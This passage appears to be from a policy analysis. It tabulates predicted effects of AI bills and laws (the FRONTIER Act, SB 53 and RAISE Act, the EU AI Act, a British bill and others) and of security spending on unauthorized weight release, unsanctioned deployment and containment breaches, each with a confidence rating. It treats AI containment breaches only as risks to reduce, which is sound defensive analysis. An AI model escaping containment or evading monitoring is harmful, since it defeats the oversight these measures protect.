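The table gives a prediction for each proposal as written, assuming it became law and officials enforced it. "Medium" confidence means field studies in other industries support the direction of the effect. "Low" means the prediction rests mainly on the legal text and the arithmetic of deterrence. Nobody has tested any of these penalties on AI developers, so no prediction deserves high confidence.

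| Measure | Unauthorized weight release | Unsanctioned deployment | Containment breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Moderate reduction, mostly because the pause leaves fewer new models to steal (low) | Large reduction in public launches, smaller for secret internal use (medium) | Fewer breaches because of less training, but more concealment of those that happen (low) |
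| FRONTIER Act | Small reduction, through companies' security duties (low) | Large reduction after an emergency order, little before one (medium) | Moderate reduction through outside verification, and faster reporting (medium) |
| British bill | Little effect (low) | Large reduction within the UK, with some work moving abroad (low) | Small reduction through inspections, with some risk of concealment (low) |
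| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Almost no effect beyond existing trade-secret law (medium) | Small reduction, mainly through publicity (low) | Somewhat more reporting, little change in the number of breaches (low) |
| EU AI Act | Small reduction, through companies' security duties (low) | Moderate reduction, larger once the Commission has fined someone (medium) | Small reduction (low) |
| Spending on security and monitoring | Large reduction, whatever the motive (medium) | Little effect on executives, more on individual staff (low) | Large reduction in simple mistakes, smaller for unknown flaws (medium) |
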